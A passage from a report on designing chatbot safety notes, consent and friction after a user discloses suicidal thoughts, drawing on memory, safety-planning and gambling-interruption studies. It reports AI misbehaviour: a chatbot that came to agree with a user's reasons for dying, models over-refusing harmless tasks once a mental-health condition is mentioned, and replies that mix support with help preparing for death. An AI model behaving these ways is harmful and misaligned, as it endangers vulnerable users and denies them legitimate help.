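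An accurate note can also become misleading. Suicidal feelings can pass quickly, as Whiteside pointed out, so a true statement about Monday night may be a poor guide to Thursday. A note worded as "The user is suicidal" will seem current for as long as it exists. "At 1 a.m. on 5 December, the user wrote that she had been thinking about killing herself and did not mention a plan" lets the model take the statement's age into account. It also keeps what Mara said separate from what the system concluded about her.

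*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for misleading memories, identifies four risks in mental health support. It does not cover safety summaries, so the last column of the table applies its categories to Mara.

| Risk | The researchers' example | What it might look like with a safety note |
|---|---|---|
| Historical label fixation | A user known to have anxiety now sleeps little without feeling tired and talks very fast, but the chatbot just extends the anxiety plan | The chatbot treats Mara as suicidal long after she has recovered |
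| Risk minimisation | After six weeks of low mood, the chatbot suggests small daily goals for another week or two | Because the note says that Mara "felt better after talking", the chatbot takes a new warning sign less seriously |
| Unqualified substitution | A user asks whether therapy workbooks are enough, and the chatbot says that they can be | The note records that a breathing exercise helped, so the chatbot offers it again instead of suggesting a person |
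| Privacy spillover | The chatbot encourages a user to post a detailed public video about their mental health | Mara asks for an advert for the dog, and the chatbot mentions her crisis in it |

In the researchers' example of label fixation, an old label keeps the chatbot from noticing that the user's new symptoms could be signs of mania, which needs different treatment. This is the opposite of the problem in the table's last column. A safety note could have the same effect for Mara. If it recorded "suicidal thoughts, no plan" and she made a plan the next day, the chatbot might react more slowly than if it had known nothing about her. Designers will miss this risk if they worry only about notes that make a chatbot too cautious.

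Xie and colleagues measured the effect of misleading memories by giving nine models a mixture of correct and misleading entries and then asking them questions on seven subjects, including health, money and road safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67% of the first-round questions with these memories and to 27% without any. Instructing the models to be critical of what they retrieved reduced the average share of unsafe answers in that round from 76% to 56%. Giving them web search and a tool to correct bad entries usually worked better, and reduced Gemini's share to 19%.

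Only 12 of the 108 questions concerned mental health, and the models are no longer current. The researchers also planted the misleading entries deliberately, so the percentages measure how much damage a bad memory can do but not how often real memories are bad. Still, the correction tool's success suggests a way to improve safety notes. If Mara writes in her second chat that she rang her sister and is now staying with her, the system could add this to the note, so that a third chat wouldn't rely only on what she said at the worst moment of the night.

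Even an accurate label might affect how a chatbot handles unrelated requests. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Some tasks were harmless versions of harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of these harmless tasks with no information about the user, 38.1% when the request began with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, and 46.0% when that description also included the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

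The job and hobbies accounted for more of the increase than the sentence about mental health did. Across the models, the effect of that sentence was modest and not always statistically reliable. In a smaller test, though, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the models may have been responding to mental health in particular. A safety note is far more alarming than a vague mention of a condition. If it made ChatGPT hesitant about ordinary questions, Mara would get worse advice about her dog without being any safer.

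### Advice that comes too early

A chatbot with an accurate note still has to judge what the person is ready for. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied this by simulating long relationships between users and an assistant with memory. They took the real chatbot histories of 22 people, each covering at least six months, and made 72 versions of a simulated user from each, varying the user's tone and knowledge of health. One language model played the user and another, Google's Gemma 4 31B, played the assistant, which kept dated facts about the user and summaries of recent chats.

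The researchers ran 14,256 simulations of 60 conversations each. In a third of them, nothing unusual happened. In the others, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Half of these users never mentioned the crisis again, and the other half brought it up again one to three times.

Min and colleagues worked with three clinicians to divide recovery into four stages. A person is first in immediate danger, then calmer but still hurting, then open to next steps, and finally rebuilding a routine. They also sorted advice by whether it helped the user get through the moment, set up continuing support or make a longer-term change. They counted advice as premature if it suited a later stage than the user's, for example if it urged a course of therapy on someone who could barely get through the night. Advice lagged if the user was ready for more,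 for example if it suggested a walk to someone who wanted to find a therapist. They did not count urgent safety advice, or anything the user had asked for, as premature.

| Result | User never mentioned the crisis again | User returned to the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that suited the user's stage | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Premature advice | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Lagging advice after suicidal thoughts | 25.9% | 20.5% |
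| Lagging advice after self-harm | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Lagging advice after an anxiety crisis | 41.6% | 25.8% |
| Conversations missing expected support after suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |
| Conversations missing expected support after self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Conversations missing expected support after an anxiety crisis | 82.7% | 66.8% |

The figures for lagging advice cover only advice given when the user was open to next steps or rebuilding, so they can't be added to the figures for premature advice. None of the falls in lagging advice was statistically reliable. The fall in premature advice was reliable, but advice that suited the user rose by only about two percentage points. When users talked about the crisis again, the assistant was less likely to give premature advice but still often misjudged what they needed.

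To check whether the assistant tended to give premature advice even without a crisis, the researchers compared its advice after a crisis with its advice in calm stretches of the same simulated conversations, matched for subject and stage of recovery. Premature advice made up 7.4% of the total after a crisis and 2.3% in the calm stretches. For suicidal thoughts alone, the figures were 6.5% and 3.2%.

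Premature advice was most common for users whose recovery had stalled, who became very upset when they returned to the subject and then withdrew from the conversation. It made up 18.4% of the advice they received, compared with 10.1% for users who were recovering steadily and 7.7% for those who felt both progress and hopelessness. The rate was lowest, at 3.4%, for users who claimed to be fine while showing signs of distress. The assistant may have handled these users with tact, or it may have taken them at their word and suggested nothing ambitious enough to be premature.

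The assistant's responses also varied with how users wrote. It gave advice in 65.4% of its turns with users who generally sounded upset, compared with 69.4% to 72.8% for the other tones. It asked upset users more questions and reassured them more, and its advice to them was slightly better timed. Long-winded users got the least suitable advice, though the differences were small.

Harmful behaviour appeared in only 1.8% of conversations after a crisis, and 68.9% included something the clinicians recommended. But the assistant often left out support the clinicians thought a person at risk needed, most commonly following up or helping to plan a next step. These omissions were much more common when the user did not mention the crisis again, as in Mara's second chat. Although the assistant had a memory system throughout, it tended not to raise the crisis unless the user did.

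Some people don't mention a crisis because they want to move on, so a missing follow-up isn't always a failure. The clinicians counted support as missing if its absence could leave the person at risk, even if the person might not have wanted it. Clinicians have good reason to use that standard, but a user who has changed the subject on purpose may see the follow-up as pestering.

The study doesn't show whether memory made the assistant's timing better or worse, because the assistant had memory in every simulation. Gemma is also a smaller model than the ones behind the main consumer chatbots, and it used ordinary memory rather than a note written for safety.

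The measurements are rough as well. A third language model assessed the conversations, and human annotators agreed with its classification of the advice about 71% of the time. The small difference between 78.3% and 80.6% is therefore weak evidence, while the large differences in missing support are more convincing. Most of the 22 people whose histories the researchers used were under 35. No real user was in crisis, so nobody knows how people would have reacted to the advice.

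### Remembering a crisis and raising it

With the note available, ChatGPT could help Mara with the dog and say nothing about the night before. But if she later asked something that could be dangerous for a person with suicidal thoughts, it could answer more carefully than it would without the note. This is the use OpenAI describes most clearly, emphasizing withholding harmful details and redirecting the conversation. The announcement doesn't say whether ChatGPT will ever mention the earlier chat to the user.

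Mentioning a carried-over note is riskier. Min and colleagues suggest that a check-in could reduce the risk of a relapse or could be an unwanted reminder, and they caution against reading their results as a call for more intervention by default. Common Sense Media described an example of unwanted reminders when it complained that Meta AI kept returning to teenagers' most worrying disclosures. PersistBench suggests that models differ widely in how well they ignore irrelevant memories. Such memories distorted GPT-5.2's answers in 4% of the cases designed to cause this error, while the median for 18 models was 53%. PersistBench counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong, and all the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be lower.

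Some models in that study also applied facts about the user to other people. If Mara asked how to support a grieving friend, such a model might respond as if the friend were suicidal, or as if there were no friend and Mara were writing about herself. The second interpretation would sometimes be right, which makes the mistake hard to remove through training.

A note's age should affect both whether a system mentions it and whether the system silently takes it into account, but not necessarily in the same way. Twenty minutes after a disclosure, it is reasonable to ask the user directly how they are. Three weeks later, the same question in the middle of a chat about recipes would probably feel intrusive, though the note might still be a good reason to take a new hint of risk seriously. A system could therefore stop mentioning a disclosure after a day or two but keep using it silently for longer.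 California's Assembly Bill 1988 would set a 72-hour window for counting a second sign of risk, but no trial has tested how long a safety note should last.

Deleting notes too soon can also hide escalating risk, which is visible only across a series of statements. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how AI companies and clinicians approach the problem, lists the failure to recognise escalating risk among the dangers of chatbot memory. If Mara wished on Monday that she wouldn't wake up, and by Friday had thought about how she might die, the change would be more informative than either statement alone. A system would lose that information if it deleted Monday's note on Wednesday or replaced it with Friday's. Keeping everything would preserve the pattern, but also every outdated label. A reasonable compromise would be to keep dated statements for a few weeks and include signs of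 recovery as well as signs of danger.

When Mara asks about finding her dog a new home, the chatbot could give its advice and then ask, "What's making you look for a new home now?" Anyone helping to rehome a dog might ask this, so the question doesn't reveal that a note exists or require Mara to discuss the night before. If she says her new flat doesn't allow pets, the chatbot can help her write the advert. If she says the dog will need someone when she is gone, the chatbot has a good reason to ask whether she is thinking about suicide.

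## Letting the user choose what to carry forward

Asking Mara why the dog needs a new home lets the chatbot act on a note without telling her that it has one. The designer could instead show her the note and let her decide what happens to it. Before she leaves the first chat, the chatbot might draft this for her:

"5 December, 1 a.m. I said I'd been thinking about killing myself. I didn't want to call 988. My sister knows I've been low. If I sound bad again, ask about it. Keep this note for two weeks."

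Mara could keep the draft, edit it or throw it away. The application adds the lines to her later chats only if she keeps them, and stops when they expire.

Parts of this already exist. ChatGPT lets users read and correct ordinary memories after they are saved, and Claude lets users give general permission to remember sensitive subjects. Neither is the same as asking a user in distress whether to carry a particular note into a new conversation. The evidence on whether asking would help is indirect. It comes from patients who wrote plans with clinicians, audits of ordinary chatbot memory, and one person who carried summaries from an old chat to a new one.

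### What memory saves without asking

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with 7,051 memory entries from 766 of them. They searched the message before each entry for a command such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for typing errors. ChatGPT had saved 95.4% of the entries without any command the researchers could detect. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found nearly the same share, 96% of 2,050 entries, in data from 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States.

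Users who gave no command may still have known that ChatGPT was saving a memory, because it sometimes shows a "memory updated" notice. The donated files don't record who saw one, and the notice didn't appear every time Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves.

Some of what ChatGPT saved was personal. Dash and colleagues classified 52% of entries as psychological, a broad category that includes goals, beliefs and fears. They also found health information in the saved memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive details unless asked. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the entries.

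Zaman and Hoque's totals don't support their claim that memory retains the riskiest disclosures in particular. The two highest privacy risk scores went to 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries. Their examples are better evidence that memory can record a passing symptom as a lasting fact about the user. An undated safety note can do the same.

The data end in February 2026. Zaman and Hoque report that by September, OpenAI had replaced the list of separate entries with a memory summary by default, so the exact shares may no longer hold. They suggest a small notice in the chat whenever ChatGPT saves a health detail, with buttons to undo or edit it. That would be enough for most topics. After a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, it would be better for ChatGPT to ask before saving, because the person might close the app before seeing the undo button.

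Waiting for users to bring it up themselves wouldn't work either. Only 25 of the 80 people Dash and colleagues studied had ever asked ChatGPT to update its memory.

### Plans written with a clinician

Mara's note resembles a safety plan, which researchers have tested in hospitals and jails. Claude's crisis banner links to a digital safety plan, but in the standard version a clinician and the patient write the plan together and agree on how to make the patient's surroundings safer.

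*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026), a scheme for judging the crisis features of apps, uses the safety plan as its model. It cites a study of 1,640 patients in veterans' emergency departments, some of whom received a plan and follow-up calls. Whether patients got the plan depended on which hospital they attended, so other differences between hospitals may explain part of the result.

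*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of people in two American jails who had attempted suicide, or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act, in the past month. Everyone received a year of monitoring and emergency referral after release. Half also wrote a safety plan in jail with a clinician, who then phoned them over the next six months. *Group-Based Suicide Safety Planning and Skills Training for Veterans* (2026) reports a smaller randomised trial in which veterans made plans in groups.

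| Study | People analysed | Outcome | With a plan | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' emergency departments | 1,640 | Suicidal behaviour within six months | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Weinstock and colleagues | 655 | Suicide events per person per year | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| Weinstock and colleagues | 655 | Suicide attempts per person per year | 1.06 | 2.35 |
| *Group-Based Suicide Safety Planning* | 207 | Any suicidal behaviour within a year | 21.8% | 27.4% |

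In the jail trial, the rate of suicide events (attempts, preparations and hospital stays) was 42% lower, and the rate of attempts was 55% lower. The difference in the group trial could easily be due to chance. Fewer people in its planning group made an actual attempt (14.9% against 26.4%), but the researchers chose that analysis afterwards.

The jail plan did not prevent or delay first events. About 45% of people with a plan and 47% of those without one had no event all year. The difference between the groups came from people with many events, since 3.5% of the planning group had ten or more, compared with 8.6% of the others. This is encouraging for anyone designing a note to carry forward, because the benefit appeared among people who had repeated events.

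The cause of the benefit is less clear. Weinstock and colleagues found that better coping, a stronger sense of belonging and more use of treatment together explained about a tenth of it. The clinician's calls may have mattered as much as the written plan. The review *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (2026) found that plans seemed to work better alongside follow-up calls and other care than alone. There is also less evidence for teenagers. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports a pooled 43% reduction in suicidal behaviour among adults but describes the studies of young people as smaller and less rigorous.

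### What changes when a chatbot holds the plan

A chatbot could store a plan, but nobody would ring Mara on Thursday to ask whether it had helped. A clinician can also question a weak plan. If Mara writes that she will call her sister, a clinician might ask whether her sister answers the phone at one in the morning and what Mara will do if she doesn't. A chatbot can ask the same questions, but no trial in the table shows that people plan as well with a chatbot as with a clinician.

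The chatbot has the advantage of already being open. Barrigón, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits*, gave 78 patients in Madrid a safety plan on their phones after an emergency visit for suicidal thoughts or an attempt. Each patient filled it in with a psychiatrist and agreed to open it in the next crisis. Over a year, only 31 (40%) opened it. Those patients were half as likely to return to emergency care for suicidal behaviour, but people able to find and open a plan in a crisis may have been coping better to begin with.

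A plan in an app helps only if the person remembers it at a bad moment. If Mara's plan were part of her chat, the chatbot could bring it up when she wrote that the thoughts were back.

### What the note should include

In July 2025, a person who was seriously considering suicide spent several days discussing it with a chatbot. By their later account, the first chat went fairly well. The chatbot challenged their reasoning and suggested a therapist. When the chat reached its length limit, they asked the chatbot for summaries and pasted them into a new chat, hoping to continue. There, the chatbot began to agree with their reasons for dying. By then they had a plan, but they backed out the day before they were going to carry it out, partly because they felt that the chatbot was pushing them and the choice was no longer their own.

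The writer believes that the summaries carried the writer's logic into the new chat without the finer points of the earlier discussion. This is plausible, because a summary of a long argument keeps its main line, which here was a case for suicide. The summaries could easily have left out details that should have alarmed the second chatbot, such as how long the crisis had lasted and how often the first chatbot had urged professional help. But the writer kept no records, so nobody can compare the summaries with the original discussion. The second chatbot might also have agreed too readily with any user, whatever the summaries contained.

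Mara's note should therefore record what happened and what she wants done about it, and leave out her reasons for wanting to die. It should also leave out promises. Clinicians once asked patients to sign "no-suicide contracts", and *Safety Planning*, a review of planning at hospital discharge, reports no evidence that these worked. Patients who broke a contract could also hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing their clinician. A line such as "I'll call 988 next time" could likewise lead Mara to hide suicidal thoughts if she doesn't call.

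Because Mara can edit the note, she might change "thinking about killing myself" to "had a bad night" out of shame, or to make the chatbot stop asking. The note would then make her seem safer than she is. Forbidding the change would defeat the purpose of asking her. A better rule is for the model to treat the note as what she chose to pass on, and never as evidence that she is out of danger.

Editing can also make a note more accurate. Dash and colleagues judged that 16% of the ChatGPT memories they studied were not directly grounded in what the user had said. Mara is the best person to notice if the chatbot has confused her with her sister.

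The order of the lines may matter too. In the Madrid app, patients opened the last two tabs least often. Those tabs covered making their surroundings safe and reasons to live. Barrigón and colleagues suspect the layout was responsible. A 36-word note could begin with the request to ask about it.

### Who can read it and when it expires

Before deciding, Mara would want to know who else can see the note. The model has to receive it, and anyone who picks up her unlocked phone could find it. The company's staff might also read it during a safety review. The app could keep the text behind a second tap and state in one sentence when staff may look at it.

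"Throw it away" also has to be accurate. OpenAI's safety summaries still work when a user has turned memory off, so a company could let Mara reject her note while keeping one of its own. If it believes it needs such a record, it should tell her: "I won't bring this up again, but a short safety record will stay for 30 days." She may dislike that, but she would know more than ChatGPT users do now.

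In the Madrid study, 90 per cent of the times patients opened their plans were in the first 100 days or so, but their returns to emergency care were spread over about 300 days. People may stop looking at a plan well before their risk has passed. What Mara said at one in the morning will be out of date within days, but her sister's support could still matter in the spring. The disclosure in the note could therefore expire after two weeks, and the helpful details after some months.

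### When to make the offer

An application can rarely detect that a chat is about to end, because people just lock their phones. In practice, offering the note "at the end" means raising it in the first chat, once the most urgent part is over. Mara can then see why the chatbot is asking, and can check the draft against her own words while they are still on the screen. But she is tired and upset, and might take talk of next time as a sign that the chatbot wants to end the conversation.

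If the chatbot makes the offer only when the new chat opens, she may be calmer, but the system must already have kept a draft without her agreement. The question also brings up suicide when she came to ask about a dog, the kind of reminder that a participant in the self-injury app study warned about, and someone else might be holding the phone.

The chatbot could ask once in the first chat and then show only a small line in later ones, such as "Using your saved note", with a way to turn it off. That line wouldn't reveal the subject to an onlooker or require Mara to answer anything. If she left the first chat before the chatbot could ask, it would be safer to ask a general question in the new one ("Do you want to bring anything over from earlier?") than to display the disclosure.

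### Who might refuse

Users in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues complained of chatbots that forgot what they had said. Offering to carry a note forward would spare some people from explaining the worst part again. The offer would also give Mara some control on a night when she may feel she has little.

But the people in most danger may be the least willing to leave a record. Some of that survey's participants had turned to AI partly because they were afraid to tell a professional. On the Quebec crisis site, far more people left when asked for a name than when asked directly about suicide. People may likewise object to a carried-over note about suicide more because it is a record than because of its subject.

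The planning studies are somewhat more hopeful. In the jail trial, 98% of those assigned to make a plan and later released took part in the planning session. These people were at very high risk, but they had already volunteered for a study and a clinician sat with them. In Madrid, the severity of suicidal thoughts did not differ detectably between patients who opened their plans and those who didn't, but a study of 78 people could miss quite a large difference.

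A designer can therefore learn very little from a refusal. Mara may say no because she feels better, because she shares her phone, or because she intends to die and doesn't want anyone to interfere. If a company relied only on notes that users had approved, it would have no note in any of these cases, including the third. This is the best argument for keeping a minimal automatic note after an explicit statement of intent, and for leaving everything less serious to the user.

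### Agreeing in advance to involve someone else

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different kind of advance consent, an optional feature launched in May that lets an adult name one person for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. That person has a week to accept the invitation. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send the alert.

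The alert reveals less than Mara's note would. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the contact learns that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and is encouraged to check in, but sees none of the chat. Staff review the conversation, and an alert goes out, only if ChatGPT has first warned the user. The user can remove the contact at any time.

The arrangement belongs to the account, so opening a new chat doesn't cancel it. It also involves someone who can knock on Mara's door, which a note can't do. But it has to be set up beforehand. If Mara named her sister at one in the morning, her sister would probably be asleep, and the feature would do nothing until she accepted the invitation.

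Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who wants chatbots to keep recommending human contact, told NPR (2026) that people in her suicide support groups wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said that ideally every user would get the offer before any emergency. But the app hadn't told NPR's reporter or several other ChatGPT users about the feature, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that the colleague was thinking of a different app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work with voice, but that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as "good" but gave no figures.

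Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never disclosed suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. Many believe they are a burden, and naming a contact means asking that person for support. She doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome that reluctance the way a trained clinician might, and she wanted to see research on the feature before concluding that it saves lives.

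Keeping a note is easier for Mara than naming a contact, since no other person has to know. She could refuse to name a contact and still keep the note. The app could also put a "send to someone" button beneath it, so that if she wanted her sister to know in the morning, she wouldn't have to find the words again.

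## Delays, confirmation steps and leaving the new chat free of friction

A note or a named contact matters only once Mara is using the second chat. The designer could also act earlier by making that chat harder to open. When she taps "new chat" at twenty past one, the app could show her a message or a question, make her wait, or block the new chat.

### What each kind of friction costs

| Kind of friction | What Mara might see | What it costs her |
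|---|---|---|
| Dismissible notice | A helpline banner that she can swipe away or ignore | A glance and perhaps a tap |
| Confirmation step | "Are you safe right now?", with buttons that she has to choose between before she can type | An answer, possibly one she doesn't want to give |
| Timed pause | A 60-second countdown | The full minute, whatever she does |
| Lockout | No new chat until morning, or until a member of staff has reviewed the last one | The conversation |

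A confirmation step may take the same few seconds as a notice, but unlike a notice, it also records an answer. If Mara taps "Yes, I'm safe" to get to the text box, the company has a record that she said she was safe, and the chatbot might use it in a later chat.

The harm a lockout does depends on what ends it. Under California's Assembly Bill 1988, a human moderator's review would end it. That might take minutes if a moderator were on duty at 1:20 in the morning, but otherwise Mara would be locked out for the rest of the night.

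### The argument for making someone wait

The argument for delay starts from how short a suicidal crisis can be. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) estimates this from repeated questions on people's phones. According to Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023), 105 adults with a history of suicidal thoughts took part for 42 days. The paper puts the average period of severe suicidal desire at 1.4 hours when the questions were frequent and 9.5 hours when they came at the usual, wider intervals. Periods of elevated intent were shorter than periods of elevated desire.

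The time between a decision and an attempt can be even shorter. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues approached 82 hospital patients within three days of an attempt, and nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt (*The Duration of the Suicidal Process*). Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found a median of 30 minutes in India (*Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*). In an American study of people who had nearly died, 24% had acted within five minutes of deciding and another 47% within an hour (cited in Means Matter's *When?*).

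These figures are approximate because they rely on survivors' accounts of their crises, and they leave out any earlier crises. In the first study, patients whose crisis had lasted longer reported a stronger intention to die, so the people whom others have the most time to help may also be the hardest to dissuade.

If the danger is brief, keeping a person away from the means of suicide until it passes can save their life. *Ambivalence model of suicidality* calls restricting access to means one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide. BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers* reports that suicides at one public site fell by 73% in the year after workers completed a physical barrier, compared with the period before installation began. A before-and-after comparison at a single site can't rule out other causes, but the fall is large. A barrier also works without anyone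 having to detect who is at risk or persuade them to accept help.

### What a delay would hold back

A barrier keeps people away from something that could kill them, but a pause before a new chat delays everything the chatbot might tell Mara, including a supportive reply if she was about to write that the thoughts had come back. If she was about to ask for dangerous information, the pause would hold her up for only 60 seconds, and the model should refuse to give her that information however long she waits.

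The app can't tell these cases apart before Mara types, and even afterwards support and danger can be hard to separate. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek support while also helping with practical preparations for death. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to give only the harmful content. If Mara is planning to die, advice on rehoming her dog could be such a preparation, but a kind question in the same reply could lead her to say what she is planning. Delaying the reply would hold back the question as well as the advice.

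A short pause is also likely to end long before the crisis does. Severe suicidal desire lasted 1.4 hours on average, and one minute is about 1% of that. An 84-minute lockout would match the average, though many episodes last longer. But if someone goes from a first thought to an attempt in ten minutes, that lockout would block the chatbot for the whole time it might have helped.

The means-restriction argument therefore supports withholding particular content more than it supports delaying the chat. It would apply more directly to delays if chatbots reliably made suicidal people worse, because then the conversation itself would be the danger.

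### Pauses before social media

The most direct tests of a pause at the moment of opening an app come from social media. People install the app one sec to reduce their mindless use of other apps. When they tap an app they have chosen to limit, one sec shows a message, makes them wait briefly and lets them turn back. In a six-week field study of 280 users, people turned back on 36% of their attempts. They also tried to open the apps less often over time, and after six weeks they were opening them 57% less.

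A follow-up experiment with 500 people tested the three parts separately. The option to turn back reduced use the most. The wait also reduced use, but the message did not.

*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports a randomised experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. After two weeks of ordinary use, each teenager faced a reflection prompt, a request to plan their use or a brief wait whenever they opened social media. Daily use fell by 38.0% with the wait and 33.8% with planning, compared with the first two weeks. Because the comparison is with the teenagers' own earlier use, some of that fall might have happened anyway.

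Both studies show that a small obstacle can turn many people away, but social media researchers count that as a success. People install one sec because they want something to stop them. If people in crisis abandoned 36% of their attempts to open a chatbot, some would go to sleep or wake a friend, and others would be alone with the same thoughts. Researchers couldn't tell these outcomes apart from a log of abandoned attempts.

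The follow-up experiment suggests a better design. If offering an alternative matters more than making users wait, the app could put a "contact someone" button beside the "start chat" button and leave out the countdown. Mara could ignore the extra button and start the chat without delay.

### Breaks and pop-ups in gambling

Gambling companies interrupt people who are already absorbed in play, which is more like interrupting a long night with a chatbot than delaying the start of a new chat. Norsk Tipping, Norway's national gambling operator, used to make anyone who had played online for about an hour take a 90-second break. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, studied 23,234 of its players. For about a month, the company randomly assigned each player either the usual break or a break with an added logout button that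 lasted 90 seconds, five minutes or fifteen minutes.

Longer breaks led players to stay away longer after the break ended. Among those who usually came back fastest, the fifteen-minute break increased this extra time by 1,863%, which would raise their median from about ten seconds to a little over three minutes. Players who used the logout button generally stayed away longest, which fits the one sec finding that people respond to an easy way to leave.

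The breaks did not change how much people bet when they returned. Most of the effect on time away disappeared after the company restored the 90-second break. However, players who had sat through more than nine of the longest breaks still stayed away at least 60% longer than before. About 97% of players in every group were still gambling after the experiment.

Earlier studies suggested that a forced break may make people keener to continue. Hopfgartner and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 141 students in which longer breaks increased cravings. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes another study, of 7,190 Norwegian players, in which a 90-second break made no difference to the next session but players spent more over the following 24 hours. The comparison group had stopped before reaching an hour, so its members may already have been less committed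 gamblers.

A pop-up that players can dismiss has less effect. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, compared two messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. The first gave the number of games played and asked whether to continue. Of the 11,232 sessions that reached it, 75 (0.67%) ended there. The company later replaced it with a message explaining that few people play so long, that the odds don't improve with time and that a break often helps. With the new message, 169 of 11,878 sessions (1.4%) ended there, roughly double the earlier share, but more than 98% still continued.

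Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, combined 18 studies and found a moderate short-term effect on behaviour, of about half a standard deviation. This is closer to the 1.4% result than it looks. Auer and Griffiths converted their own result to a similar scale by dividing the natural logarithm of an odds ratio of 2.13 by 1.81, which gives 0.42. A standardised effect near 0.4 can therefore mean that about seven more people in a thousand stopped.

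*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* calls the evidence on general pop-ups mixed. In one of the studies it reviews, negative and self-evaluative messages were associated with more gambling. In another, warnings slowed people who were winning but not people who were losing. Losing money is different from being suicidal, but a designer should not assume that a message tested on calm users will work on someone in distress.

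### Warnings that people stop noticing

Someone who starts ten chats a day would see an opening notice ten times. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) showed people computer security warnings on five consecutive days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight.

In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the private data each app requested. They heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed, but the decline was slower when the warning's appearance changed each time. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that these changes led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

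Doctors also tire of alerts. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. If users' response to a helpline notice fell at the same rate, the fifth notice would get about a quarter of the response to the first. Chatbot users might behave differently, but showing a notice in every new chat would use up attention that they may need to give it in a crisis.

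Varying the notice might help, but the variations Vance and colleagues used included a red background and a jiggling box, which suit a malware warning better than a message to a frightened person. Showing the notice less often is simpler.

| Study | What counted as success | Nearest question for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| One sec field study | Opening social media less | Does a pause stop people from starting a chat? |
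| Hopfgartner and colleagues | Staying away longer | Does a forced break end a long night of chatting? |
| Auer and Griffiths | Stopping when a message appears | Does a break reminder get people to stop? |
| Vance and colleagues | Heeding a warning after seeing it many times | Does Mara still read the tenth helpline notice? |

The warning research is the closest match, because a helpline notice can't work if nobody reads it. In the other three, the goal is less use. None of the four measured whether people felt safer or contacted anyone.

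### The break reminders that the law requires

California's SB 243 requires a mild form of friction for known minors. Every three hours during a continuing interaction, the chatbot must remind them to take a break and tell them that they are talking to an AI. New York requires operators to repeat a notice every three hours that the user isn't communicating with a human. That rule also covers adults and doesn't mention a break. A company can comply with either law by showing a notice that the user can dismiss.

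Three hours is a long time between reminders. The gambling messages in these studies appeared after about an hour, and Bjørseth and colleagues note that New Zealand requires gambling machines in venues to interrupt play at least every 30 minutes. SB 243 also doesn't specify whether a new chat ends a continuing interaction. If an operator times each chat separately, a 15-year-old who starts a new one every hour could talk all night without seeing a reminder. Timing use across the whole account would fit the law's purpose better, and the company would need to store only how long the child had been using the app.

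The gambling results suggest that few children will stop because of a reminder. A reminder may still help by telling a child that the companion isn't a person, but its wording matters in a crisis. "Time for a break?" could sound like a dismissal to a teenager who has just written about wanting to die. The operator could comply by writing, "You've been talking to an AI for three hours, and a break might help. Is anyone at home you could sit with?"

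### The case for letting the chat open at once

The best argument against delay is that a person in crisis may have no other help that is easy to reach. In the crisis survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 32% of the 53 respondents said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. One clinician the researchers interviewed said that crises also happen outside office hours, and the paper cites research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and three in the morning. Respondent R33 had turned to ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort."

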